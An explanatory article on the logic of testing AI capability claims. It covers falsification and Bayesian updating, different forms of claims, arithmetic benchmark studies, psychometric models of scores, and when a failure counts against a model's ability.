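# How Evidence Refutes or Supports Claims About What AI Models Can Do

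## How refuting a claim differs from supporting it

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do over a stated set of tasks and conditions, such as "this model can repair faults in software it has never seen" or "this model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon". Training a model, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not produce a list of its abilities, so its developers, the companies that want to use it, and the governments that regulate it base these claims on tests.

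Benchmarks supply much of the evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The task family is the whole set of tasks that a claim is about, and a test covers only part of it. A benchmark might contain 500 software bugs, while the claim concerns every bug that a programmer might give the model next year. Documents use these terms differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside testers called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide uses "evaluation" for a set of test tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

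Philosophers were arguing about the step from the part to the whole long before anyone built a language model. Their stock example concerns birds.

### One black swan, many white ones

Take the claim that all swans are white. It has consequences that anyone can check, for instance that the next swan on the lake will be white. Suppose the next swan turns out to be black:

- If all swans are white, the next swan on the lake is white.
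- The next swan on the lake is not white.
- So it is false that all swans are white.

Logicians call this form of argument *modus tollens*, and it is valid: whenever both premises are true, the conclusion is true as well. The observer need not know how many swans there are or whether this lake is typical. Now suppose the next swan is white:

- If all swans are white, the next swan on the lake is white.
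- The next swan on the lake is white.
- So all swans are white.

Inferring that a claim is true because its prediction came true is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. If all swans are white, every swan we observe will be white, but observing only white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, because there could be a black one we haven't seen. Even ten thousand white swans don't fix the argument, because each one only confirms the same prediction again. Similarly, a pupil who gets twenty sums right may know how to add, or may have memorized those twenty answers.

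The philosopher Karl Popper traced the difference to the form of universal statements, which cover every case of a kind. A singular statement reports a particular observation, such as the colour of one swan on one lake. In "A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems", the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German, 1959 in English), Popper wrote that universal statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". This is his asymmetry between verifying and falsifying.

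Adding the premise that unobserved swans resemble observed ones would make the fallacious argument valid. But that premise is itself a universal statement about the world, and Popper asked how anyone could know it. We could learn it from experience only by inferring again from observed cases to unobserved ones, which would need another premise, and so on without end. In an AI test, the extra premise would be that the untested tasks are like the tested ones. Testers may have good reasons to believe this, from how they sampled the tasks or what they know about the model, but a list of successes alone does not include those reasons.

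Popper held that a passed test supports a theory only for the time being, since a later test may overthrow it. He called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", but he denied that survival made it even probable, and here he disagreed with those who reason with probabilities.

A counterexample, meaning a single case that contradicts a claim, refutes the claim only if it is sound, meaning that the contradiction remains after someone has checked the task, the scoring and the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that one genuine counter-instance is enough in logic, but that in scientific practice bias or measurement error can produce a conflict that is only apparent.

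A sound counterexample can refute a universal claim but may tell people little about what usually happens. In *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, an essay on what experiments are for in cognitive science, Sean Trott points out that a single black swan disproves "all swans are white" yet may hardly change what colour anyone should expect the next swan to be. Similarly, a model that solves 999 of 1,000 bookkeeping tasks refutes the claim that it always solves them, but a bookkeeper may not mind. One failure in 1,000 cases refutes the claim that a model never reveals a patient's records just as conclusively, but it matters more if people were relying on there being no exceptions.

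### Claims that one success proves

Statements about "some" cases work the opposite way from statements about "all" cases. "Some swans are black" is an existential statement, which asserts that at least one case exists. One black swan proves it, but no number of white swans refutes it, because a black one may be elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else.

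Denying a universal claim means asserting an existential one, and vice versa. For example, any observation that refutes "all swans are white" proves "some swan is not white". A universal claim can also be worded negatively. "All As are X" means the same as "no A is not-X", and on Popper's reading the law of conservation of energy amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine".

Many capability claims are worded negatively. "The model cannot break into this system" means that no attempt, under the conditions the claim allows, ends in a break-in. This is a universal claim, so one sound success refutes it, while a hundred failures can only support it. "The model can break into this system at least once" is an existential claim, so one sound success proves it, and a hundred failures do not refute it. The word "can" alone does not tell a reader which kind of claim is meant, because in ordinary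 speech it often implies more than one success. Someone who says that a model can do the company's accounts means more than that it did them once.

With AI models, failures are weak evidence against "can at least once" partly because a model's result depends on how testers ask for it. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The harness is the software that supplies a model's tools and memory during a test and scores its answers. The Network's guide splits this software into a "scaffold", which manages the model's tools and context, and an "evaluation framework", which sends it tasks and logs the results. The guide also warns that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. A tester who reports no successes in 200 attempts has therefore shown only that the model failed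 200 times in that harness, with that much elicitation. Someone with a better harness may get a success on the next attempt without contradicting the first tester's report.

Testers can prove a universal claim, as well as refute it, when it covers few enough cases to check them all. If a tester runs a model on 500 tasks and it solves every one, the statement "the model solved all 500 on this run" needs no inference. But "the model always solves these 500 tasks" remains unproven, because it also covers attempts that nobody has made yet, and those could turn out differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. One cause is the way a provider batches requests together.

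### How much a success is worth

Deductive logic sorts arguments into valid and invalid, and by that standard neither the first white swan nor the thousandth supports the claim that all swans are white. Hardly anyone reasons that way in practice. Probability theory allows for degrees of support, and its central rule is Bayes' theorem, one form of which takes a single multiplication.

The rule works with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a result: it is how many times more probable the result is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. The odds form of the theorem then reads:

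odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone claims that a model solves every problem in a family of school algebra problems, and the only rival explanation is that it solves 90% of them. A tester who has no idea which is true gives the claim a probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The tester draws a problem at random and the model solves it. This result was certain under the claim and 90% likely under the rival, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. The odds become 1.11 to 1, which raises the tester's belief in the claim from 50% to 52.6%.

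Each independent success multiplies the ratio by only about 1.11, but the effect compounds. After 20 successes the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9²⁰, or about 8.2, and belief in the claim is about 89%. After 44 successes belief passes 99%, but no number of successes can bring it to 100%.

If the model then fails one problem, and there is no doubt about the failure, the likelihood ratio is 0 ÷ 0.1 = 0, because the failure was impossible under the claim and had a 10% chance under the rival. Any odds multiplied by zero are zero, so the tester's belief in the claim drops to zero, whether the failure comes after the 20 successes or after 20,000.

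The ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that one result doesn't change the probability of the next. If the 20 problems were one problem in 20 wordings, a model that solved one would almost certainly solve the rest under the rival hypothesis too. The later successes would then add almost no evidence, and belief would stay close to 52.6%.

The gain also depends heavily on how good the rival is. Every case in the table starts from even odds and uses a claim that guarantees success.

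| Success rate under the rival | Likelihood ratio of one success | Belief after 1 success | Belief after 20 successes | Successes needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 66.7% | 99.9999% | 7 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 52.6% | 89.2% | 44 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 50.3% | 55.0% | 458 |

The same 20 successes nearly rule out a mediocre rival hypothesis but are only weak evidence against a strong one. In his 2003 tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, traces this to the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is false. A theorist can make a prediction so definite that the numerator, the probability of the result if the theory is true, is 1, but has no control over the denominator. Newton's theory of gravity kept succeeding for as long as it did because, as physicists later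 found, Einstein's theory predicts nearly the same results.

Popper's preference for risky tests fits this arithmetic, whatever he thought of probable theories. His favourite example was Einstein's theory, which implied that light bends towards massive bodies. Newtonian physics made this highly improbable, but Eddington's observations of 1919 matched the prediction. When a rival theory makes a result very unlikely, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is small, so the ratio is large.

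How probable a claim is after a run of successes also depends on how probable the tester thought it was beforehand. Yudkowsky's main example is a screening test for breast cancer. One woman in a hundred in the screened group has the disease. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not, a likelihood ratio of about 8.3. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 1% to only 7.8%, though most doctors in the studies he cites guessed between 70% and 80%. The 20 algebra successes have almost the same ratio, 8.2. They would raise a tester's probability that the model solves every problem in the family from 1% to 7.7%, and 1% is not an unreasonable starting point for a claim that allows no exceptions. The certain failure, by contrast, reduces the probability to zero for optimists and sceptics alike.

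### Refutation as the limit of ordinary updating

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a success and a failure both change the odds on a claim by multiplying them by a likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky argues from this that Popper's principle, that evidence can refute theories but never establish them, is a special case of the theorem. A failure is strong evidence against a claim that gave it almost no chance, while a success is weak evidence whenever something else would also have produced it. His example is a result with a probability of 0.0001% if the theory is true and 1% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 10,000, so a person who began at even odds now gives the theory about one chance in 10,000, which is still not zero.

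The algebra example shows how belief in a claim after one failure approaches zero as the claim permits fewer failures. The rival still fails 10% of the time, but the claim now permits a rare failure. If the claim allows one failure in 100, a single failure lowers belief from 50% to 9.1%. If it allows one in 1,000, belief falls to 1%, and if one in 10,000, to 0.1%. If it allows none, belief falls to zero, which is the same conclusion *modus tollens* gives.

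Yudkowsky concludes that Popper was wrong to treat falsification as having its own rules, and he is right that mathematically one rule, Bayes' theorem, covers both refutation and support. But the deductive argument that a failure refutes a claim needs no starting odds and no estimate of how probable the failure would be if a rival claim were true, so even someone who refuses to assign probabilities to claims can use it. It works only if the claim rules out the failure entirely and the failure is beyond doubt.

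The possible changes in belief must also balance, so that the average belief expected after a test equals the belief before it. Before the first algebra problem, the tester's belief in the claim is 50%. The claim gives success a probability of 100% and the rival gives it 90%, so the tester expects success with a probability of 95%. A success will raise belief to 52.6%, and a failure, which has a 5% chance, will drop it to zero. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average 50%. The likely rise has to be small to balance the unlikely fall to zero. A test can therefore support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. Popper's example of an empty statement was "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no weather can refute. Any weather has a likelihood ratio of 1 for such a statement and leaves belief unchanged. Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues*, an online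 explainer, treats falsifiability as a condition for getting strong likelihood ratios. "The model is good at mathematics" has much the same problem as Popper's example until someone says which score would count against it.

Many capability claims are about rates, such as "the model solves 99% of these problems", and a single failure can't conclusively refute them. Suppose the rival claim is that the model solves 90%, and the two claims start out equally likely. One failure then lowers the probability of the 99% claim from 50% to 9.1%. Each later success multiplies its odds by 1.1, so 25 successes in a row bring its probability back above 50%.

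## Stating a capability claim so that it can be tested

To test the claim "the model can add", a tester first has to decide which numbers it covers, whether the model may use a calculator, and what counts as a right answer. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), a study of whether models can find counterexamples to wrong solutions, defines a claim in a way that requires these decisions. A claim consists of a set of conditions and a proposition, and it is true if every input that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions but makes the proposition false. If the condition is "two whole numbers of up to 20 digits" and the proposition is "the model gives their sum", a pair of 40-digit numbers that the model adds incorrectly is not a counterexample.

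If a capability claim doesn't state its conditions, people can read the same result in opposite ways. The prompts in *Semantic Deception* (2025) contain additions of three to five digits written in invented symbols, with a dictionary that translates them into ordinary digits and operators. A wrong answer shows that the model failed to add in a notation the prompt had just explained, but it counts against the claim that the model can add only if that claim covers such notations. Results also depend on the scoring rule. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of addition, accepts any answer that contains the right sum. When the sum is 1234, "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passes, while "1 234" fails because of the space.

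### Five forms of claim

Once a claim's conditions are clear, its form determines what a single result can show about it. In the table, r is below 100%.

| Form of claim | One sound success | One sound failure | Many successes | Many failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on every task in a family | Slight support | Refutes it | Strong support, but no proof unless they cover the whole family | Refute it and show how far it is from true |
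| Can do it at least once, under some conditions | Proves it | Almost no evidence | Prove it and show that the first was no fluke | Evidence against it, which grows with the range of conditions tried |
| Succeeds at a rate of at least r | Slight support | Slight evidence against it | Support it if the share of successes is well above r | Strong evidence against it if the share of successes is well below r |
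| Cannot do it under any allowed conditions | Refutes it | Slight support | Refute it and show how easily the model succeeds | Support it for the conditions tried |
| Has a general ability, such as "can reason" | Unclear until someone says what the ability predicts | Unclear for the same reason | Support a narrower claim about tasks like these | Count against that narrower claim |

The claim "the model can add" can take any of these forms, and the Google study shows how each fares when tested. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model for the sums, for a total of 10,000 additions per model. They tested seven systems from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose makers have since released newer models.

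The first form of the claim is that the model correctly adds any two numbers of up to 100 digits. All seven systems made mistakes, so the claim is false for all of them. These systems included a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually computed the sum with a short program, but sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied the result. One genuine failure per system would have been enough to refute the claim. The rest of the 10,000 answers show that accuracy falls as the numbers get longer.

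The second form requires only that the model gives the right sum of two 100-digit numbers in at least one set-up, so one correct answer proves it. If the model used a program, though, the answer proves the claim for the model and the program together, and people may disagree about whether "the model" was meant to include the program. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the trained network alone, and treat the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing words as background conditions. They regard this boundary as largely a matter of convention, so a claim can put it elsewhere as long as it states where.

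A capability claim can state a rate, for example that the model gets at least 99% of random 20-digit additions right. People usually judge machine-learning models this way because they expect occasional mistakes. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, contrast this with ordinary software, whose specification is a hard rule, so a single wrong output is a bug. But an average can hide failures that matter. Yang and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector tested only on sunny pictures, and they recommend separate claims, for instance about pedestrians in wheelchairs or in extreme weather.

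A rate also depends on how testers pick the tasks. Bie and colleagues drew equally many pairs for each length, so one-digit sums weigh as much as 100-digit ones. If they had picked at random from all numbers of up to 100 digits, about 90% would have had exactly 100 digits. A model that added perfectly up to 50 digits and always failed beyond that would score 50% by the first method and practically 0% by the second.

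The fourth form is the claim that the model cannot add two 100-digit numbers without tools. One correct answer would refute it, because the chance of guessing 100 digits is negligible. A one-digit sum is much easier to guess, so refuting "cannot add one-digit numbers" would take more than one success. Failures support the claim better when testers have tried hard to get the model to succeed. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts and found none that produced significantly better accuracy, which is some support, though only for prompts of that kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that results depend on the user's skill in giving instructions, which makes it particularly hard to be sure that a system lacks a capability.

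In its fifth form the claim might be that the model understands addition. Some AI systems have won medals at international mathematics competitions, yet the models in the Google study got long sums wrong. A medal would be excellent evidence that a person can add, but it is much weaker evidence for a model, because abilities that go together in people need not go together in models. Even many correct sums may support the claim less than they seem to. A model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from columns it has not reached. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that language models rely on the shortcut of looking only one column ahead. With two numbers, the next column settles the carry unless its digits add up to exactly 9. With four numbers, many more totals leave the carry open, and accuracy falls. A long run of correct two-number sums is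 therefore much better evidence that a model can add two numbers than that it understands addition.

### Families small enough to test completely

Two-digit addition is a family small enough for testers to check every task. The 90 two-digit numbers make 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs, and a model can answer them all in one session. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested a slightly larger family, all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Llama therefore got 200 sums wrong, and the family has no untested sums that could change this result.

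Even a test of all 8,100 two-digit sums covers only one wording of the question and one run, so if a model's output is partly random, the test only estimates its error rate. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting each sum wrong every time someone asks. It would get all 8,100 right in about 44% of complete runs, and a tester who saw one of these runs might conclude that it never fails. If the numbers can be any length, there are infinitely many sums, and no finite test can cover them all.

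### What "reliably" and "tries" leave open

Someone who says that a model can add usually means something stronger than "it adds correctly at least once" and weaker than "it adds correctly every time". Harding and Sharadin try to work out what the claim does mean. To show that "at least once" is too weak, they imagine a program that picks every next word at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including the right answer to any sum, so by that standard it can do everything. They argue that a high success rate isn't enough either. Their example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has already seen each vase with its label. He can recognize these vases, but that doesn't make him able to detect forgeries.

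*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* proposes that a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions under which, reliably across tasks, the model succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task.

A model can "try" in this sense without having intentions. Under one proposed test, an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. When the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, so it was following the instruction and not adding. A wrong answer can also count as an attempt. A model that gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for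 24 + 34, however the user words the question, is trying to add but getting the wrong answer.

On this analysis, a single success or failure can't settle whether a model has a capability. One success doesn't show that the model succeeds at a high rate, and a failure, or even a low success rate, under one prompt leaves open whether another prompt would work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the analysis and notes that a failed performance does not necessarily mean that the competence is missing. A high success rate under any one set of conditions is good evidence for a capability, but evidence against it has to build up as testers try more sets of conditions without finding a high rate.

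The word "reliably" doesn't specify a success rate. Llama3.1-8B can add two numbers below 100 if the threshold is 95%, but not if it is 99%, even though nobody disputes its score. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold vary with the capability, and note that a single occurrence may be a concern for something like producing hate speech. That is reasonable, but two people who accept the analysis and the data can still disagree about whether a model has a capability if they use different thresholds.

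"Tries" is harder to pin down. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so testers have no harmless rewording to check. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behaviour alone may not settle which explanation is best, and that researchers may have to look inside the model. Their procedure can also inflate success rates, because testers discard outputs that aren't attempts and calculate success on the rest. A model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones has a success rate of 60%. If a tester decides that 38 of the wrong answers weren't real attempts, the rate rises to 60 out of 62, or 97%. Harding and Sharadin warn against strong conclusions when few attempts remain. They also require testers to fix their test for trying in advance, since testers could otherwise excuse any failure by saying the model wasn't trying.

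Models that refuse requests are a harder case. Developers train them on people's preferences between answers, and Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, while the ability remains. Clever prompts can often bring the behaviour back, which fits their view. But they concede that perfect training would be a problem for their analysis. If no prompt ever produced an attempt, most people would say the model had lost the ability, while the analysis might still count it as able.

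### A score is an inference

Harding and Sharadin ask what a capability is. In *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson (2026) examine what readers assume when they treat a score as a measure of a capability. They argue that going from "85% on this benchmark" to "capable at this subject" is an inference that depends on a theory of how ability produces right and wrong answers. Most reports don't state this theory. Jo and Wilson take several such theories from psychometrics, the study of how to measure people's abilities through tests.

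The oldest is classical test theory:

observed score = true score + random error

Classical test theory treats a test score as the test-taker's true score plus an error. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the test-taker's ability, so the average score over many equivalent tests approaches the true score. Under this theory, a model's capability is its average share of right answers, and every question is equally informative. Jo and Wilson find that virtually all widely used benchmarks rely on this assumption.

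Item response theory gives each question its own properties. In its simplest version,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With θ = 1 and a = 1, a question of difficulty 0 has a 73% chance of a right answer, and one of difficulty 2 has a 27% chance. Two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions with different values of a.

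A third approach, the cognitive diagnostic model, replaces the single ability with a list of skills. Jo and Wilson's example is the question 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker who has the required skills can still get it wrong, with slip probability s, and one who lacks them can still get it right by luck or a shortcut, with guess probability g. In the usual version a question requires all of its skills, but in another any one of them is enough.

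How strongly an answer counts as evidence that a model has the skills depends on the slip probability s and the guess probability g. A right answer has a likelihood ratio of (1 − s) ÷ g, and a wrong answer has a ratio of s ÷ (1 − g). Suppose the slip probability is 5% and the model has to write out its answer, so the guess probability is only 1%. A right answer then has a ratio of 95, which raises a tester's probability that the model has the skills from 50% to about 99%. A wrong answer lowers it from 50% to about 5%. If the same question offers four options, the guess probability is at least 25% for a model that picks at random, and a right answer has a ratio of at most 3.8. If the slip probability were zero, one wrong answer would prove that a skill was missing, and if the guess probability were zero, one right answer would prove that the model had all the skills. For most real questions,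 neither probability is zero.

Jo and Wilson compared classical test theory with item response theory by testing seven small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on eight tasks such as judging causes, spotting sarcasm and finding rhymes. They used 20 rewordings of each question. The two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category, and item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

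The skill models disagreed more. The cognitive diagnostic model could explain poor film recommendations only as a lack of social reasoning. A second model, in which skills can depend on one another, also included world knowledge. It attributed much of the poor performance to a lack of world knowledge and gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning. Jo and Wilson applied both to the same test results, so the conclusion "weak at social reasoning" depends on the tester's list of skills as well as the AI model's performance.

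Rewording the questions also changed the scores. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On causal judgment, a smaller Qwen model beat the largest one under the original wording but lost to it under the rewordings, and the order of two Gemma models also reversed. Jo and Wilson report that, for single questions, results under one wording differed from that question's mean by 10 to 50 points on average. This range probably overstates the effect of wording, because each model appears to have answered each rewording only once, at a setting that makes answers partly random. A model that was right half the time under every wording would also show a gap of 50 points.

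The largest of the seven models has 7 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to leading systems. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the gap between original and reworded questions was roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. The disagreement between theories doesn't depend on model size, because the theories define ability differently.

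Jo and Wilson consider the objection that a benchmark only has to predict how a model will do in use, so nobody needs a theory of the model's hidden abilities. They agree that such prediction is the final test, but argue that unclear inferences can still make people overconfident. The objection is strongest when the test tasks closely resemble the job, and weakest for general claims such as "can reason", where the tasks stand in for something else. If testers state a theory behind a general claim, results can at least contradict it, and Jo and Wilson propose that testers record their theory on an Evaluation Card.

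*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives an example of a stated theory. It infers a profile of eight abilities for each system, whereas a leaderboard would give one number. For most systems, semantic memory, language and social cognition are among the strongest abilities, while action planning and object permanence (knowing that hidden things still exist) are among the weakest. Such a profile leads to more specific predictions than the claim that a system "can reason", so testers can refute it more easily.

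### Narrowing a claim after a counterexample

When a model fails, people usually narrow the claim. "The model adds any two numbers" becomes "the model adds any two numbers of up to 20 digits". The added condition rules out some former counterexamples. Narrowing the claim is often the right thing to do. For example, the narrower claim is just as useful to a company whose invoice amounts never exceed 12 digits.

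Revising a refuted claim is honest if its author admits that the old claim was false and sets the new limit using something anyone can check before the model answers, such as the number of digits. If the only sign of confusion is a wrong answer, no result could refute the claim "The model adds any two numbers unless it gets confused." No result could support it either, as with Popper's statement that it will rain or not rain. A defender can also make a claim irrefutable without rewording it, by deciding after each failure that the prompt was strange or that the model wasn't trying. Either excuse may be true, but the defender then needs a way to recognize such cases that doesn't depend on the answer, and has to apply it to the successes as well.

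Some boundaries are easy to check but arbitrary, such as "up to 100 digits, except 37, 41 and 58". A boundary with a reason behind it is more useful, because the reason usually predicts something new. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which makes sense given that its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits before the model processes them. That explanation can be tested on other models that split numbers in the same way.

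They call a carry "close" when a column adds up to 9 or 10, just below or just at the point where a 1 moves to the next column. They propose that a model gets each close carry wrong independently with probability p, so an addition with n close carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In random numbers, about one column in five has a close carry. If p were 1%, and there were no other errors, a 20-digit addition would come out right about 96% of the time and a 100-digit one about 83%. The formula also predicts that a model will make almost none of these errors on long additions with no close carries, which a tester could check by constructing such additions.

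If a tester uses a model's past failures to decide where a capability claim applies, the claim needs to be tested on new data, even if the boundary is well chosen. Suppose a model gets 99% of additions right at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and a tester tries 100 at each length. The chance of seeing no failures at a given length is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 37 of the 100 lengths will look perfect by luck. The tester could then claim that the model never fails at those 37 lengths and cite 3,700 successes as evidence. But the tester picked those lengths because they had no failures, so the record would look perfect whether the claim was true or false, and its likelihood ratio is 1. In 3,700 new additions at the same lengths, the model would fail about 37 times.

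The new tasks have to come from the narrowed family, and the tester has to set its boundary before seeing the answers. The number of tasks needed depends on the claimed success rate. The original results for numbers of up to 20 digits would count in full if the tester had written down that limit before asking the first question.

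## Deciding whether a failure counts against the claim

Before anyone narrows a capability claim or gives it up, they need to establish that the failure came from the model. Suppose someone claims that a model can solve any Sudoku puzzle, and it fails one. The prediction that it would succeed depended on the claim, but also on auxiliary assumptions, the things a test takes for granted besides the claim. Here the tester assumed that the puzzle had a solution, that the checking program worked, and that the model had room to write its answer. The argument therefore runs:

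- If the claim and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, the model solves the puzzle.
- The model doesn't solve the puzzle.
- So the claim is false, or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is.

By *modus tollens*, a failed prediction shows that either the claim or one of the assumptions used to derive the prediction is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. Quine added that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

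When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an auxiliary assumption, once rightly and once wrongly. The first case was Uranus, in the first half of the 19th century. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury strayed too, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Le Verrier's two proposals were equally reasonable, and astronomers could find out which was right only because they could look for the planets.

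### Five checks on a failure

A tester can go through the auxiliary assumptions in order:

1. Does the failure recur? Run the same task several more times with the same settings. Crashed tools and lost connections often disappear.
2. Is the task solvable? Find a solution, or a proof that one exists, using only what the model received.
3. Is the scoring right? Read the answer that failed, then give the scorer several correct answers written in different ways.
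4. Did a format or length limit cause the failure? Look for answers that stop halfway or break only a formatting rule, and ask for the same content in another form.
5. Does the claim cover this case? Compare the task with the conditions that someone wrote down before the test.

A failure that passes the last four checks is sound. Whether it also has to recur depends on the form of the claim. A single failure refutes the claim that a model always succeeds at a task, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that the model can succeed. Even a failure that recurs every time isn't necessarily caused by the model, since the task may be unsolvable.

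Testers also need to check some of the successes. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the scorer wrongly fails six of those and wrongly passes six of the other 40. The errors cancel out and the score is 60. If the tester inspects only the failures, they will correct the six wrong fails but miss the six wrong passes, and the score will rise to 66.

### When a capable model fails

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can know the material but panic and fail the exam, or pass without knowing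 it by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily use the distinction to question models' successes, but rarely to question their failures. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

A model can fail a task because the task demands something beyond the ability being tested. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models were sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They asked models which of the two numbered sentences was better English, and also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question requires an explicit judgment about grammar, which a model may be unable to make even if it follows the grammar.

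A failure can also come from a limit on computation. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before answering. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The same limit affects ordinary language models when a tester demands an immediate answer, without intermediate steps.

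A third cause of failure is interference inside the model. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network learned a general method for adding, but answers it had memorized earlier still made it less accurate on new sums. Its accuracy on those sums improved after further training removed the memorized answers.

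A factor excuses a failure only if it passes two tests that Millière and Rathkopf apply to the grammar example. It must lower performance, and it must be conceptually separate from the ability in question. People can disagree about whether a factor is separate. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that models matched or beat the average person at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program. Counting positions is a different ability from seeing an analogy, but people solving the same puzzle also have to keep track of positions.

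Language models have often given the wrong number of r's in "strawberry". They don't receive the word letter by letter, because software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Strawberry" may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) therefore compare the mistake to a limit of perception, from which little follows about a model's ability to reason. This comparison gives a reason not to count the mistake against a broad claim such as "the model can count", but the mistake still refutes "the model can count the letters in any English word", whatever its cause.

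If tokens explain the error, the model should count the letters correctly when someone types the word with spaces between them. If it still miscounts, tokens don't fully explain the error. Webb and colleagues' defence of models depended on the claim that they count unreliably without tools.

A failure does not always show inability, but it is also an error to assume that something else must explain it. Grzankowski and colleagues allow someone to go on attributing a capability after a failure only if a plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the absence of the capability does. The best way to check such an explanation is to remove the suspected cause and repeat the test. For example, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people beat models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and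 the models had received none. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. If removing the suspected cause does not improve the result, the explanation becomes much less plausible.

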